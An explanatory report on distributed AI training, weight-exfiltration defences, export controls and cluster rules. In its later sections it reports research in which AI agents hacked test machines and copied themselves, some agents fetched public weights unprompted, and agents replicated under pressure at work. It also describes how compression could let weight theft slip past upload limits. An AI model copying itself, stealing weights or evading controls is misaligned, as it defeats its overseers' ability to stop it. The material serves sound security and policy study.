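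The networks are also smaller than Epoch AI thought. It estimated that Covenant AI's network ran at 9 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per second, about 300 times slower than the largest data centres. But the 17 or so participants training Covenant-72B processed about 200 million tokens in each 21-minute round, which works out at only 7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP per second, about 4,000 times slower than those data centres.

On the other hand, the gap between these networks and company-trained models has narrowed. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than 10²⁶ FLOP, which is about 200 times what Covenant-72B took. To do that much computation in 100 days, a network would need around 2,900 participants like Covenant's, who would together spend about $340 million on chips. They would also need a different way to exchange data. In Covenant's system, each participant downloads every other participant's contribution, which with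 2,900 participants would take over three hours per 20-minute round, even at 4 Gbit/s. Averaging so many copies would raise the cost further. A large company could pay this, but it would get a better model by putting the chips in one place.

### Who could stop a run

Long, who works at Pluralis, accepts that decentralised training creates a serious danger, which he calls the "No-Off Problem". A company can cut the power to a dangerous model, but a model spread over a network keeps running as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. Stopping it would require nearly all participants to leave at about the same time. If the model earns them money, many will refuse to leave, and others will have a reason to join. A persuasive model might also recruit participants itself.

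Every large run so far has had at least one central point where it could have been stopped. Macrocosmos rented all of Orion's chips. Pluralis alone operated two essential stages, and it could decline to renew the digital pass that outside machines needed. Avraham and colleagues state that the run "was not decentralized", although they want later versions to work without a central organiser. Covenant-72B relied on a validator to choose contributions and on one company, Cloudflare, to store them.

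Whoever controls the payments may be able to stop a run too. In April 2026, Covenant AI left Bittensor and accused its co-founder Jacob Steeves of controlling the network (The Block, *'It is decentralization theatre': Covenant AI exits Bittensor, TAO drops 15%*, 2026). According to Unchained, Covenant's founder alleged that Steeves had cut off payments to its projects. Steeves replied that he has no power to do this (The Block, *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit*, 2026), and public accounts don't settle who is right.

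If developers remove these points of control, Long sees one emergency measure left, in which outsiders join the run and deliberately send bad gradients until the model is ruined. But a network that pays strangers needs checks against such sabotage, and the better those checks are, the less likely the measure is to work. After that, Long thinks only physical action, such as cutting communication lines, might remain.

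Stopping a training run also has no effect on copies of the model that people have already downloaded. Covenant AI published its model for anyone to use, as some companies do with models trained in ordinary data centres. Kryś and colleagues point out that running such a model on a large scale still takes specialised chips, most of them in data centres where governments can intervene. Governments would lose that option if a network also ran the finished model on its participants' machines.

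### Whether it makes AI safer or more dangerous

Kryś and colleagues also worry about proliferation, the spread of powerful AI to people who might misuse it. Decentralised training currently adds little to this risk, because DeepSeek-V3, which anyone can download, took seven times as much computation as Covenant-72B and came out over a year earlier. The concern would become more serious if companies stopped releasing their models, because decentralised projects might then be the main source of new downloadable models.

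Another worry is that governments would have nobody to supervise. A public run is hard to hide because it has to advertise for participants, and Bittensor publicly records the account numbers of contributors. But accounts can change hands, so an observer can see the run without knowing who is behind it. A closed group, such as one splitting its chips among small sites to evade a rule, could avoid even that much attention.

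Long argues that decentralised training would reduce overall risk despite the No-Off Problem. The argument depends on shared control, openness and a way of preventing misuse.

Shared control is meant to keep a few companies or countries from dominating AI, and to give smaller countries a say in models they could not afford alone. Kryś and colleagues see this as a benefit. But under Long's plan, people own the model in proportion to the computing power they contribute, so those with the most chips would have the most influence. Long also expects companies to stop racing each other once cooperation produces better models. For now, the networks compete with each other too. 0G, which develops rival training software, publishes a point-by-point comparison of its system with Covenant-72B.

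Letting everyone see the training data and methods wouldn't eliminate the risk of models with hidden harmful behaviour, although Long claims it would. Developers often can't predict a model's behaviour from its data, and anonymous participants have new opportunities to tamper with training. This openness also doesn't require a decentralised network. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) describes a project that publishes its code, experiments and training logs while training on donated computing power. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token, so training it on 18 trillion tokens takes about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times as much as Covenant-72B.

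To prevent misuse, Long wants models that nobody can extract from the network. Each participant would hold only a fragment, and collecting the whole model would cost more than training a new one. Users could then run it only through the network, and nobody could secretly retrain it to remove its safeguards. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026), by Pluralis researchers, develops the idea further. Pluralis-8B didn't have this protection against Pluralis itself, which organised the training and held all the pieces because it had machines at every stage. Making models unextractable also conflicts with openness, because outside researchers couldn't examine the complete model, and it makes the No-Off Problem worse, because people could control the model only within the network.

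Another benefit, according to Kryś and colleagues, is that people could train models on private data, such as conversations or recordings from cars, without handing it over to a company. The large runs haven't tested this, since Covenant-72B and Pluralis-8B both trained mainly on public web text.

The strongest benefits and worst danger that Long describes both depend on networks that can match the leading companies, and Epoch AI's figures make that unlikely before 2030. Smaller networks still matter for regulation, because rules that rely on training happening in large data centres can't reach models that people can train without one. Judging by Covenant-72B, the limit for training without a large data centre is about 5 × 10²³ FLOP today, and a network as fast as Folding@home would raise it to 2 × 10²⁵.

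## What network limits mean for AI agents that copy themselves or work together

Training demands far more from a network than any use of the finished model. This matters for AI agents, which are models that software runs in a loop so they can use tools and carry out long tasks on their own. Some researchers worry that agents could copy themselves to computers outside their developer's control, or work together in large groups without supervision. They would have to move a model's parameters, run the model on the new machines and send each other messages. A slow link can delay moving the parameters by months, and it can slow a large model's answers if the model is split across distant machines. It hardly affects messages, which are only text.

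### How long a model takes to copy

A model's parameters, or weights, form a file so large that latency adds no noticeable time to copying it. The table compares a 1 TB model, about the size of DeepSeek-V3, with a small model of 27 billion parameters at 2 bytes each.

| Bandwidth | 54 GB model | 1 TB model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Mbit/s | 5 days | 93 days |
| 100 Mbit/s | 72 minutes | 22 hours |
| 1 Gbit/s | 7 minutes | 2.2 hours |
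| 10 Gbit/s | 43 seconds | 13 minutes |

Ordinary networks therefore don't prevent a patient thief from copying a model. One 400 Gbit/s link, like those in DeepSeek's cluster, could send the larger model in 20 seconds. Copying takes months only if the developer deliberately limits how much data can leave.

### Upload limits as a defence against theft

In Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024), Ryan Greenblatt proposed limiting how much data a data centre can send out. A model is too large to leak in seconds, unlike most secrets, such as emails or source code. If the data centre sends out less data in total than the size of the model, nobody can steal the whole model over the network, even with control of every computer inside. Greenblatt suggests using several independent devices to count the data on the outgoing cables, and cables that physically can't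 carry much.

The difficulty is that customers need the model's output. Greenblatt imagined a future model of 100 TB that writes a short book for every person on Earth, or 800 trillion tokens. If each token took 0.1 bits to send, the text would total 10 TB, a tenth of the model's size. To compress text that far, the company would keep copies of a weaker model inside and outside the protected area. The weaker model would predict what the stronger one will write, and the data centre would send only the information needed to correct its predictions. In a small experiment, this took less than 1 bit per token, but Greenblatt thought it unlikely to reach 0.1 without further measures. At 1 bit per token, the books would take up 100 TB, as much as the model.

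Greenblatt estimated a 25% chance that the proposal would cheaply rule out theft over the network, and a 60% chance that it would at least be a useful extra defence. Thieves could still carry the data out of the building.

In May 2025, Anthropic announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict the data leaving the systems that hold its models. The controls were among more than 100 security measures in ASL-3, a stricter set of safeguards that the company introduced with Claude Opus 4. Security systems can block outgoing traffic that looks unusual. Anthropic did not give a figure for the limit, but said it expected to lower the limit until a thief would probably be caught before finishing the theft. In the accompanying report, Anthropic calls the measure experimental and says it may eventually have to keep models on networks with no outside connection. ASL-3 is meant to stop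 criminals and corporate spies, and the report excludes attacks by national governments from its scope.

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) aims for security that could plausibly stop attacks by even the most capable governments. Its first version concentrates on measures that companies must plan years ahead, such as buildings and hardware. An upload limit built into the cables and switches fits this focus well, because it still works if attackers control the software.

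Such a cap on outbound data conflicts with multi-site training, in which every exchange between sites can be as large as the model. A company that uses both would have to treat all its linked sites as one protected area and limit only the data that leaves that area. It would also have to protect the links between the sites.

Upload limits also resemble caps on the links between groups of chips, which are meant to stop large training runs. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* discusses the two together.

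### What weakens upload limits

The protection is weaker for smaller models. Greenblatt's 100 TB was a guess about a distant successor to GPT-4, and today's best models are probably much smaller. By the Chinchilla rule, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP produces a model with about 900 billion parameters, or 0.9 TB at 1 byte each. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less compute than that. A sparse model could have several times as many parameters and still be far smaller than 100 TB.

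Companies also send out a lot of text. Greenblatt quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that the company generated about 100 billion words a day, or roughly 140 billion tokens. At 1 bit per token, that is 1 TB in 57 days, and usage has grown since. A limit that allows all this text out would therefore also allow a 1 TB model out within two months, so such limits are better at slowing theft than ruling it out. However, a thief would have to replace nearly all the output with stolen data, which customers would notice at once.

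Better compression of the output would allow lower limits. In *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026) compressed chatbot text to 9% of its original size without loss, or about 1.5 bits per token. Having the model rewrite its answers more briefly reduced them to about 3%. In their most extreme scheme, a small model outside the protected area drafts an answer, and the large model inside replies only yes or no to ten questions about it. The small model then solved between 7% and 72% of the problems that only the stronger models could solve at first, depending on the test.

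Most of that improvement didn't come from the large model. When the small model answered its own questions, it did at least as well in three of the eight tests, and in the other five the large model's answers added at most about 9 percentage points. For now, receiving ten bits from the large model is much less useful than receiving its full answer.

Thieves can use compression too. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) point out that a stolen model doesn't have to work immediately, because the thief can repair it with further training. They compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of its original training data. Its score on the MMLU test fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%.

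They also estimated how long a theft would take. The table applies their formula to a 3.6 TB model with 100 million daily users and a thief who can divert 0.02% of the traffic sent to those users.

| What each user receives per day | Uncompressed | Compressed 32-fold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 pages of text | 16 years | 6 months |
| Text and one image | 4 months | 4 days |
| Text, image and 30 minutes of voice | 6 days | 4 hours |
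| All of these and 30 minutes of video | 4 hours | 7 minutes |

The right-hand column is speculative. Brown and colleagues call 32-fold compression extreme. A model with 7 billion parameters did much worse than the smaller one. Its MMLU score fell from 70.5% to 48.5% at 1.5 bits per parameter, though it also received less retraining. Brown and colleagues think larger models may be easier to compress and could perhaps be shrunk 160-fold, but they inferred this from how closely the compressed parameters matched the originals and didn't test whether the model still worked.

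The differences between the rows are more robust. Images, voice and video contain so much data that a limit on outgoing data high enough to allow them hardly protects the model. A company can avoid this by generating them on separate servers, so that only text leaves the servers that hold the language model.

A company can also check the text for hidden data. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes estimating how likely it is that the claimed model produced each token. This puts an upper bound on how much stolen data the output could hide, so a thief would get less data out under the same upload limit.

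### Running a model on scattered machines

Whoever copies a model still needs chips to run it. At 1 byte per parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs the memory of at least nine H100s. If no single machine has that much memory, they must split the model across several.

Large models need fast links to generate text quickly. For each token, the chips must read every parameter in use from memory. DeepSeek-V3 uses about 37 GB of parameters per token, which take 12 milliseconds to read on a chip that reads 3 TB per second. With tensor parallelism, eight chips can each read an eighth of the parameters in 1.5 milliseconds, but they must combine their results about 120 times per token, twice for each of some 60 layers. With pipeline parallelism, the chips take turns. This is slower in a data centre, but the data crosses between machines only eight times per token, counting the return to the start.

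The table gives rough calculated times for eight machines, each with enough memory for its share. The assumed delay per exchange is 10 microseconds in a data centre and 20 milliseconds between homes with 100 Mbit/s connections.

| Arrangement | Time per token | 1,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|
| Tensor parallelism in a data centre | 3 milliseconds | 3 seconds |
| Pipeline parallelism in a data centre | 12 milliseconds | 12 seconds |
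| Pipeline parallelism between homes | 180 milliseconds | 3 minutes |
| Tensor parallelism between homes | at least 2.4 seconds | at least 40 minutes |

When the model generates text, latency causes nearly all of the delay between homes. One token's intermediate results are only 14 kB, which a 100 Mbit/s link sends in about a millisecond. The same link could carry about 870 tokens per second in total, so a scattered group of machines could work on many slow answers at once. Bandwidth matters more when the model reads, because the intermediate results for a 10,000-token document come to 143 MB and take 11 seconds to cross one link.

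An agent could tolerate this if it had days to finish a task. Using a smaller model that fits on one machine would be faster. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) ran an agent with 122 billion parameters on two H100s, which rent for $5 to $8 an hour, and one with 27 billion on a single A100, which rents for $1 to $2. A high-end consumer graphics card can run a model the size of the smaller one.

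### Messages between agents

Agents that work together mostly exchange text, which takes little bandwidth. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, until then an unsolved Millennium Prize problem about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 agents found the solution in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). If each agent wrote 50 tokens per second without a break and sent every token to shared storage at 4 bytes each, the whole group would produce 16 Mbit/s, which a good home connection could carry. Over 88 hours, it would produce about 630 GB, slightly less than a single copy of DeepSeek-V3.

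Reading is harder, because no agent could keep up with half a million tokens per second from the rest of the group. But the limit is computation rather than bandwidth, and the agents can get around it by sharing summaries. Latency is also unimportant, since an agent that takes 20 seconds to write a message loses little if the message arrives a tenth of a second late.

A bandwidth limit can't stop agents from coordinating unless it is so low that it also stops ordinary use of the model. Agents also don't need to run near the model, since software anywhere in the world can send it text and receive its answers.

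### Tests of self-replication

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems for dangerous abilities, described the threat of "rogue replication" in 2024. In Air and colleagues' summary, agents would acquire computing power and evade attempts to shut them down. If they succeeded, there would be no single point from which to turn them all off, as is also true of a model spread over a public training network.

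The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) separately tests the skills a model would need to copy itself, using a set of 20 evaluations called RepliBench. The tasks include passing a financial service's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud company. In early 2023, the best model succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these evaluations, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to install themselves on new machines and keep access to them. AISI cautions in *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* that even a perfect score wouldn't necessarily mean that a model could replicate in the real world or would try to.

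Air and colleagues at Palisade Research tested the whole sequence by giving an agent the address of a second machine with a deliberately planted security flaw. The agent had to break in, copy a model and its supporting software, and start a copy that answered requests. The Qwen models, which anyone can download, copied themselves. Claude and GPT agents couldn't copy themselves because Anthropic and OpenAI don't release the models' parameters, so they copied the 122-billion-parameter Qwen model instead.

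| Agent | Working copies | Success rate without refusals | Success rate in all runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The first and last Claude models in the table are only nine months apart, and stronger ones have come out since. The 122-billion-parameter Qwen agent had more trouble copying itself than breaking in. It took full control of the target in 30 of the 47 runs in which it didn't refuse, but produced only nine working copies. Air and colleagues attribute most of the failures after break-in to agents running out of space in their context windows and to file transfers that took too long.

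The copied files totaled about 119 GB, and each replication took 30 to 60 minutes. Moving that much data in an hour requires an average speed of at least 260 Mbit/s. At 1 Mbit/s, the transfer would take 11 days, about as long as a typical company takes to discover an intruder (10 days, according to a 2024 figure from the security firm Mandiant). An upload limit could therefore give defenders time to react.

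But this works only if the model has to come from the infected machine. In some runs, the agent instead downloaded the published Qwen model from Hugging Face, without the researchers suggesting it. The agent then had to send only its instructions and some software from the first machine, and no practical upload limit would stop that. Upload limits can therefore protect a company's secret models, but they do little to contain public ones.

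Air and colleagues also tested whether copies could make further copies. In a single successful demonstration on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, the 27-billion-parameter model copied itself three times in a row in 2 hours and 41 minutes, with no human help after the first instruction, before the researchers stopped it. In the laboratory, the larger Qwen agent succeeded in 19% of attempts at the first step, 9% at the second and 6% at the third, again excluding refusals. If the steps were independent, about one attempt in 1,000 would complete all three, although a copy that failed could try again.

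Real targets would be much harder than the test machines, which had simple flaws, no active defences and suitable chips already installed. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck outside the laboratory would be finding machines with such chips that an agent could reach and break into. Experts interviewed for Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* were more worried about criminals using agents to automate familiar attacks than about agents escaping on their own.

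There is less evidence on whether agents would replicate without being told to. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its tests, but they also cite an experiment in which over half of the tested models tried to replicate under pressure at work. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) describes a similar setup, in which an agent manages a cluster under heavy demand or with too few resources, and its instructions never mention replication. The results of such tests are hard to interpret because a competent administrator would also start extra copies of an overloaded service.

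Agents may not have to leave their developer's data centre to escape supervision. METR studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and concluded in its *Progress Report* (2026) that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people knowing. These agents would use the company's own chips and copy of the model, so an upload limit would not stop them. To find them, the company would have to know what its chips were running.

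## Bandwidth and distance in laws and export controls

A law on large training runs has to define which chips count as working together. Legislators and officials in the United States and Europe have tried several criteria, including link speed, physical space and the total computation in a run. For one year, US export rules restricted chips partly by the speed of their links. A Chinese company trained a leading model on chips whose links NVIDIA had slowed to satisfy those rules.

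### How laws define a cluster

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 applied from October 2023 until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. It required companies to tell the government about their large computing clusters, including where they were. A cluster counted if its machines were "physically co-located in a single datacenter", were connected by a network of over 100 Gbit/s, and had a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. About 50,000 H100s reach that capacity in 8-bit arithmetic, and about 100,000 in 16-bit arithmetic. The order did not specify which to use.

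The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs US export controls, proposed detailed reporting requirements in *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). The law firm Mayer Brown (2024) notes that the proposal raised the network threshold to 300 Gbit/s. Its definition, quoted in Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, covers machines "transitively connected by data center networking of greater than 300 Gbit/s" and no longer requires them to be in a single data centre. "Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster. BIS never finalised the rule.

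US export rules prohibit exporting many kinds of chips for use in a supercomputer in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. The rules define a supercomputer by how much computing power fits into a given space. A system qualifies if it can reach 100 petaflop/s (10¹⁷ operations per second) in 64-bit arithmetic, or 200 petaflop/s in 32-bit arithmetic, "within a 41,600 ft3 or smaller envelope". That is the volume of a cube about 10.6 metres on a side.

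The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 set their thresholds by the amount of computation that goes into a model, regardless of the hardware. The AI Act requires safety evaluations of a model when "the cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. It requires developers to report serious incidents and be open about their safety practices, with penalties of up to $1 million, according to Rahman.

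### One run at two sites

Suppose a developer has 30,000 H100s at each of two sites 100 km apart and trains one model across both for three months. At the speed DeepSeek's chips achieved, the run would take about 1.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The two sites together can perform 1.2 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second.

| Rule | What it measures | Does it cover this run? |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Computing speed within one data centre | No, each site is below the threshold |
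| 2024 proposed rule | Computing speed of machines with links over 300 Gbit/s | Only if the sites have a fast enough link |
| US definition of a supercomputer | Computing speed within 41,600 cubic feet | Yes, each site qualifies alone, but the rule applies only in embargoed countries |
| EU AI Act | Training computation above 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | Training computation above 10²⁶ FLOP | Yes |

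Under the executive order, the developer could have connected the two sites with any amount of fibre without having to report them. The 2024 proposal would have closed that gap for data parallelism. For a model of DeepSeek-V3's size, sending one gradient at 300 Gbit/s takes 36 seconds, longer than a typical training step, so the developer would want a faster link and would then have to report the cluster.

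But low-communication training would get around the proposal. With 10-second steps and an exchange every 100 steps, the sites would need only about 11 Gbit/s on average, and training just two copies of the model reduces quality little, if at all. The wording also doesn't make clear whether 100 km of fibre counts as "data center networking", or whether several slower cables used in parallel count as one fast link.

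The definition of a supercomputer has a different weakness, which is that it depends on how closely the chips are packed. In April 2025, the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, examined the H20, a chip NVIDIA made for the Chinese market. It calculated that about 2,700 H20s reach 200 petaflop/s and, in a standard layout, take up roughly 15,300 cubic feet, including the aisles. If a company spread the same racks over nearly three times as much space, the cluster would apparently fall outside the definition, however many chips it had. The cables would be somewhat longer, but this would barely affect training.

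The result also depends on what counts as 32-bit arithmetic. IFP uses the chips' speed in TF32, an NVIDIA format that takes 32-bit numbers but rounds them before multiplying. By that measure, DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s could reach about 1,000 petaflop/s, five times the threshold, and IFP thinks the cluster probably broke the rule. In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, they would reach about 140 petaflop/s, which is below the threshold.

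The EU and California laws apply whether or not a training run is split across sites, but neither gives inspectors a physical object to look for. Rahman estimates that exceeding the thresholds with chips in groups of at most 16 H100-equivalents, the size above which one proposed treaty would require registration, would take about $31 million of hardware for 10²⁵ FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10²⁶. The 10²⁶ FLOP run would be so inefficient that its model would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Either developer would break the law by failing to report the run, but the authorities might never find out.

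Better algorithms can also weaken these thresholds. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. A model trained with that little computation falls below SB 53's threshold, however capable it is.

### The chip rules of 2022 and 2023

In October 2022, BIS issued new controls on advanced chips for China. A chip needed a licence if it exceeded two thresholds at once:

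- Its processing performance was at least 4,800. This is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on.
- It could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, counting both directions. That is 2,400 Gbit/s each way.

The thresholds closely matched NVIDIA's A100, which had values of 4,992 for the first and 600 for the second. Because the controls covered only chips that met both thresholds, NVIDIA could avoid them by slowing the links without reducing arithmetic speed. The A800 was an A100 with 400 GB/s links. The H800 was an H100 with its links cut from 900 to 400 GB/s, and it was as fast as the H100 in the number formats used for AI training.

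NVIDIA announced the H800 in March 2023, and Chinese companies could buy it for nearly seven months. In October 2023, BIS removed link speed from the criteria for restricted chips. A processing performance score of 4,800 was now enough to restrict a chip regardless of its link speed, and chips with much lower scores also needed a licence if their performance per area of silicon was high enough. The H800 scores about 15,800. The government told NVIDIA on 23 October to stop exporting it immediately, but DeepSeek could already have had the chips it needed by then.

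### How DeepSeek used the H800

DeepSeek-V3 came out 14 months after the ban. DeepSeek trained it without tensor parallelism but still had to move a lot of expert traffic. It divided the model's layers into 16 pipeline stages and spread each layer's experts over 64 chips in eight servers.

According to DeepSeek's technical report, a chip could send about 160 GB/s to others in the same server and 50 GB/s to other servers. The links inside the server were therefore 3.2 times as fast, even after NVIDIA had slowed them. DeepSeek's software took advantage of this by sending a token's data in two hops:

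- The data crosses the network once for each server that holds one of the token's experts, and arrives at the chip in the same position as the sender.
- That chip forwards the data over the server's internal links to the chips that hold the experts.

DeepSeek sends each token to at most four servers. In the time the token's data takes to cross the network to one server, the links inside that server can pass it to an average of 3.2 experts. DeepSeek could therefore have used up to 13 experts per token without increasing communication time, but it chose 8.

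Even with this routing, expert traffic would have taken about as long as the computation if the chips had done them one after the other. DeepSeek's pipeline schedule, DualPipe, feeds slices of the batch in from both ends of the pipeline. It pairs the forward pass of one slice with the backward pass of another, so the chips can compute on one while the other's data is in transit. Each chip must hold two sets of parameters, but the extra memory is manageable because the experts are spread across so many chips.

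To work around slow links, DeepSeek also set aside 20 of each chip's 132 processing units (15%) for communication. Those units could otherwise have done arithmetic.

### Why the H800 is a weak test of link limits

DeepSeek-V3 shows that a skilled developer with time to adapt can train a leading model despite a moderate cut in link speed, but it doesn't show that limits on links are ineffective in general. DeepSeek chose the model's architecture, its routing and the division of work to suit its chips. Anyone setting a limit on links should expect developers to respond this way, and should not base the limit on how much data today's training methods need to transfer.

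But the 2022 rule was a mild limit, and NVIDIA slowed only the links between chips inside a server. On the H800, these kept 44% of the H100's speed. The network between DeepSeek's servers ran at 400 Gbit/s per chip, the same as in many H100 clusters. Proposals to cap the links between groups of chips would restrict that network, and much more severely than the 2022 rule restricted the H800's internal links. DeepSeek's two-hop routing would not help under such a cap, because it also needs a fast network between servers.

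The run also used only 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, thousands of times less than the amount at which data movement should start to reduce efficiency on H100s. Slower links might matter more in a run with a hundred times as many chips.

Nobody has published a comparison of the same training run on H100s, so how much the slower links slowed training is unknown. DeepSeek's chips averaged about 17% of their rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Some of the shortfall must be due to communication, but part of the work used slower 16-bit arithmetic, and no training run reaches the full rated speed.

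DeepSeek's chief executive complained that US policy restricted the supply of chips. "Bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem," he said, in a remark quoted by IFP. This fits the technical evidence, since the 2022 rule let Chinese companies buy chips with the H100's full arithmetic speed, and engineers could make up for much of the lost bandwidth between chips.

### Chips and network equipment since 2023

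NVIDIA responded to the 2023 rule with the H20, which cuts arithmetic speed instead of link bandwidth. It has about a seventh of the H100's arithmetic speed but the same 900 GB/s links, which are more than twice as fast as the H800's. IFP cites an estimate that the H20 runs finished models about 20% faster than the H100. Its slow arithmetic makes it poorly suited to pretraining, but this matters less when a model generates text, so the chip is useful for reinforcement learning.

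In early 2025, three Chinese companies ordered about 1.3 million H20s for $16 billion. IFP calculated that the companies would have to divide the chips among at least 494 separate clusters to keep each below the supercomputer threshold, and argued that exporters should treat such an order as a warning sign. Soon afterwards, NVIDIA disclosed that the US government had objected to H20 exports because of the supercomputer rule.

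A January 2026 rule, by contrast, allowed case-by-case licences for sales to China of chips such as NVIDIA's H200. According to BIS, a chip must have a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB/s to qualify. Memory bandwidth is how fast a chip can read its own memory, so this threshold doesn't limit links to other chips. The H200's links run at 900 GB/s, like the H100's. The rule also caps shipments of each product to China and Macau at half of what its maker ships for use in the United States (Federal Register, 2026).

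Link speed still appears elsewhere in the export rules. A category of less sensitive chips, which IFP quotes as it stood in April 2025, includes any chip that can exchange 150 GB/s or more with other chips. Read literally, this covers the main chips in large network switches, which handle tens of terabits per second. Exporters may not send chips in this category to China for use in a supercomputer, so the rule restricts some network hardware as well as AI chips.

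An older entry on the US control list covers equipment specially designed to combine computers into a more powerful system, if each link carries more than 2 GB/s (16 Gbit/s) in one direction. It exempts "network access controllers", which include the ordinary cards that connect a server to a network. Both provisions control who may buy the equipment, but neither limits how fast a company may connect the chips it already has. Chinese companies such as Huawei also make their own switches.

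### Renting chips in another country

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import advanced chips could usually rent chips located in another country. BIS had concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that supplying computing power over a network was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exception. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre in the world that the supplier knows will provide "significant volumes of compute" to companies based in China, Macau or other embargoed countries. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the requirement also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already serve them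 have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those in online shops, is exempt.

"Significant" means a combined processing performance of more than 12 million. That is about 760 H100s or 330 B200s, and the B200s would fit in five racks. DeepSeek's training cluster would total about 32 million, so a Chinese company would need a licensed data centre to rent the same number of H100s abroad. A cluster just below the threshold, running at DeepSeek's per-chip speed for three months, could complete a training run of about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, around 60% of the compute used to train DeepSeek-V3.

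This rule's threshold applies to a single data centre or to several "linked data centers", according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). The law firm describes linked data centres as facilities that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The test is based on how the sites work together and sets no minimum link speed or maximum distance.

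Suppose a cloud company rents a Chinese customer 500 H100s at each of two sites 100 km apart. Each site scores 7.9 million, but together they reach 15.8 million. If the company runs the sites as one system, it needs a licence, even if the customer uses low-communication training over a slow link. The definition could also cover data centres that never train a model together, because ordinary cloud services balance workloads and copy data between sites. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to check whether their computing power counts together and suggests commenting on the threshold before BIS revises the rule.

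The rule is harder to apply when the customer makes the connection. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s, just below the threshold, from each of two unrelated companies and send model updates between the two sites over the internet. The data centres would have no agreement to share work. BIS requires the providers to investigate who owns their customers, which could reveal a customer hiding behind a shell company, but neither provider would learn what the customer was renting from the other.

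BIS also now requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which it considers likely routes for smuggling. American companies are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*. These reports could help officials track the chips, but officials would also need to know who was using the chips at each site to detect the two rentals.

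## Registering and concentrating large groups of chips

Officials could spot a training run split between two unrelated data centres if they already knew where every large group of chips was and who was using it. Several proposals would therefore make owners register such groups, and the strictest would also move the chips into a limited number of declared sites. The case for doing this has five steps:

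1. Training a leading model takes an enormous amount of computation, and so a great many chips.
2. Those chips need fast links to each other.
3. Fast links are practical only over short distances, so the chips sit together in large sites.
4. Outsiders can find large sites.
5. A government that can find the sites can control what people train there.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) lists three properties that make computing power a better target for regulation than data or algorithms. It is detectable because large training runs draw a lot of electricity, excludable because governments can refuse people access to advanced chips, and quantifiable because anyone with the records can count operations.

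### How well the steps hold up

Leading models still take an enormous amount of computation, but the amount needed for any given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates of this decline that range from 3-fold to 60-fold per year. A model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over four years at the lowest rate, or in about 13 months at the highest.

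The claim that chips need fast links is the weakest step in the argument. Companies can connect distant sites with enough fibre, and low-communication methods such as DiLoCo work over slow connections. Chips sit together mainly because that is cheaper and simpler. A strict law could change that, because developers would have a reason to prefer small sites if only large ones were inspected. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with bank customers who split a deposit into pieces too small for the bank to report.

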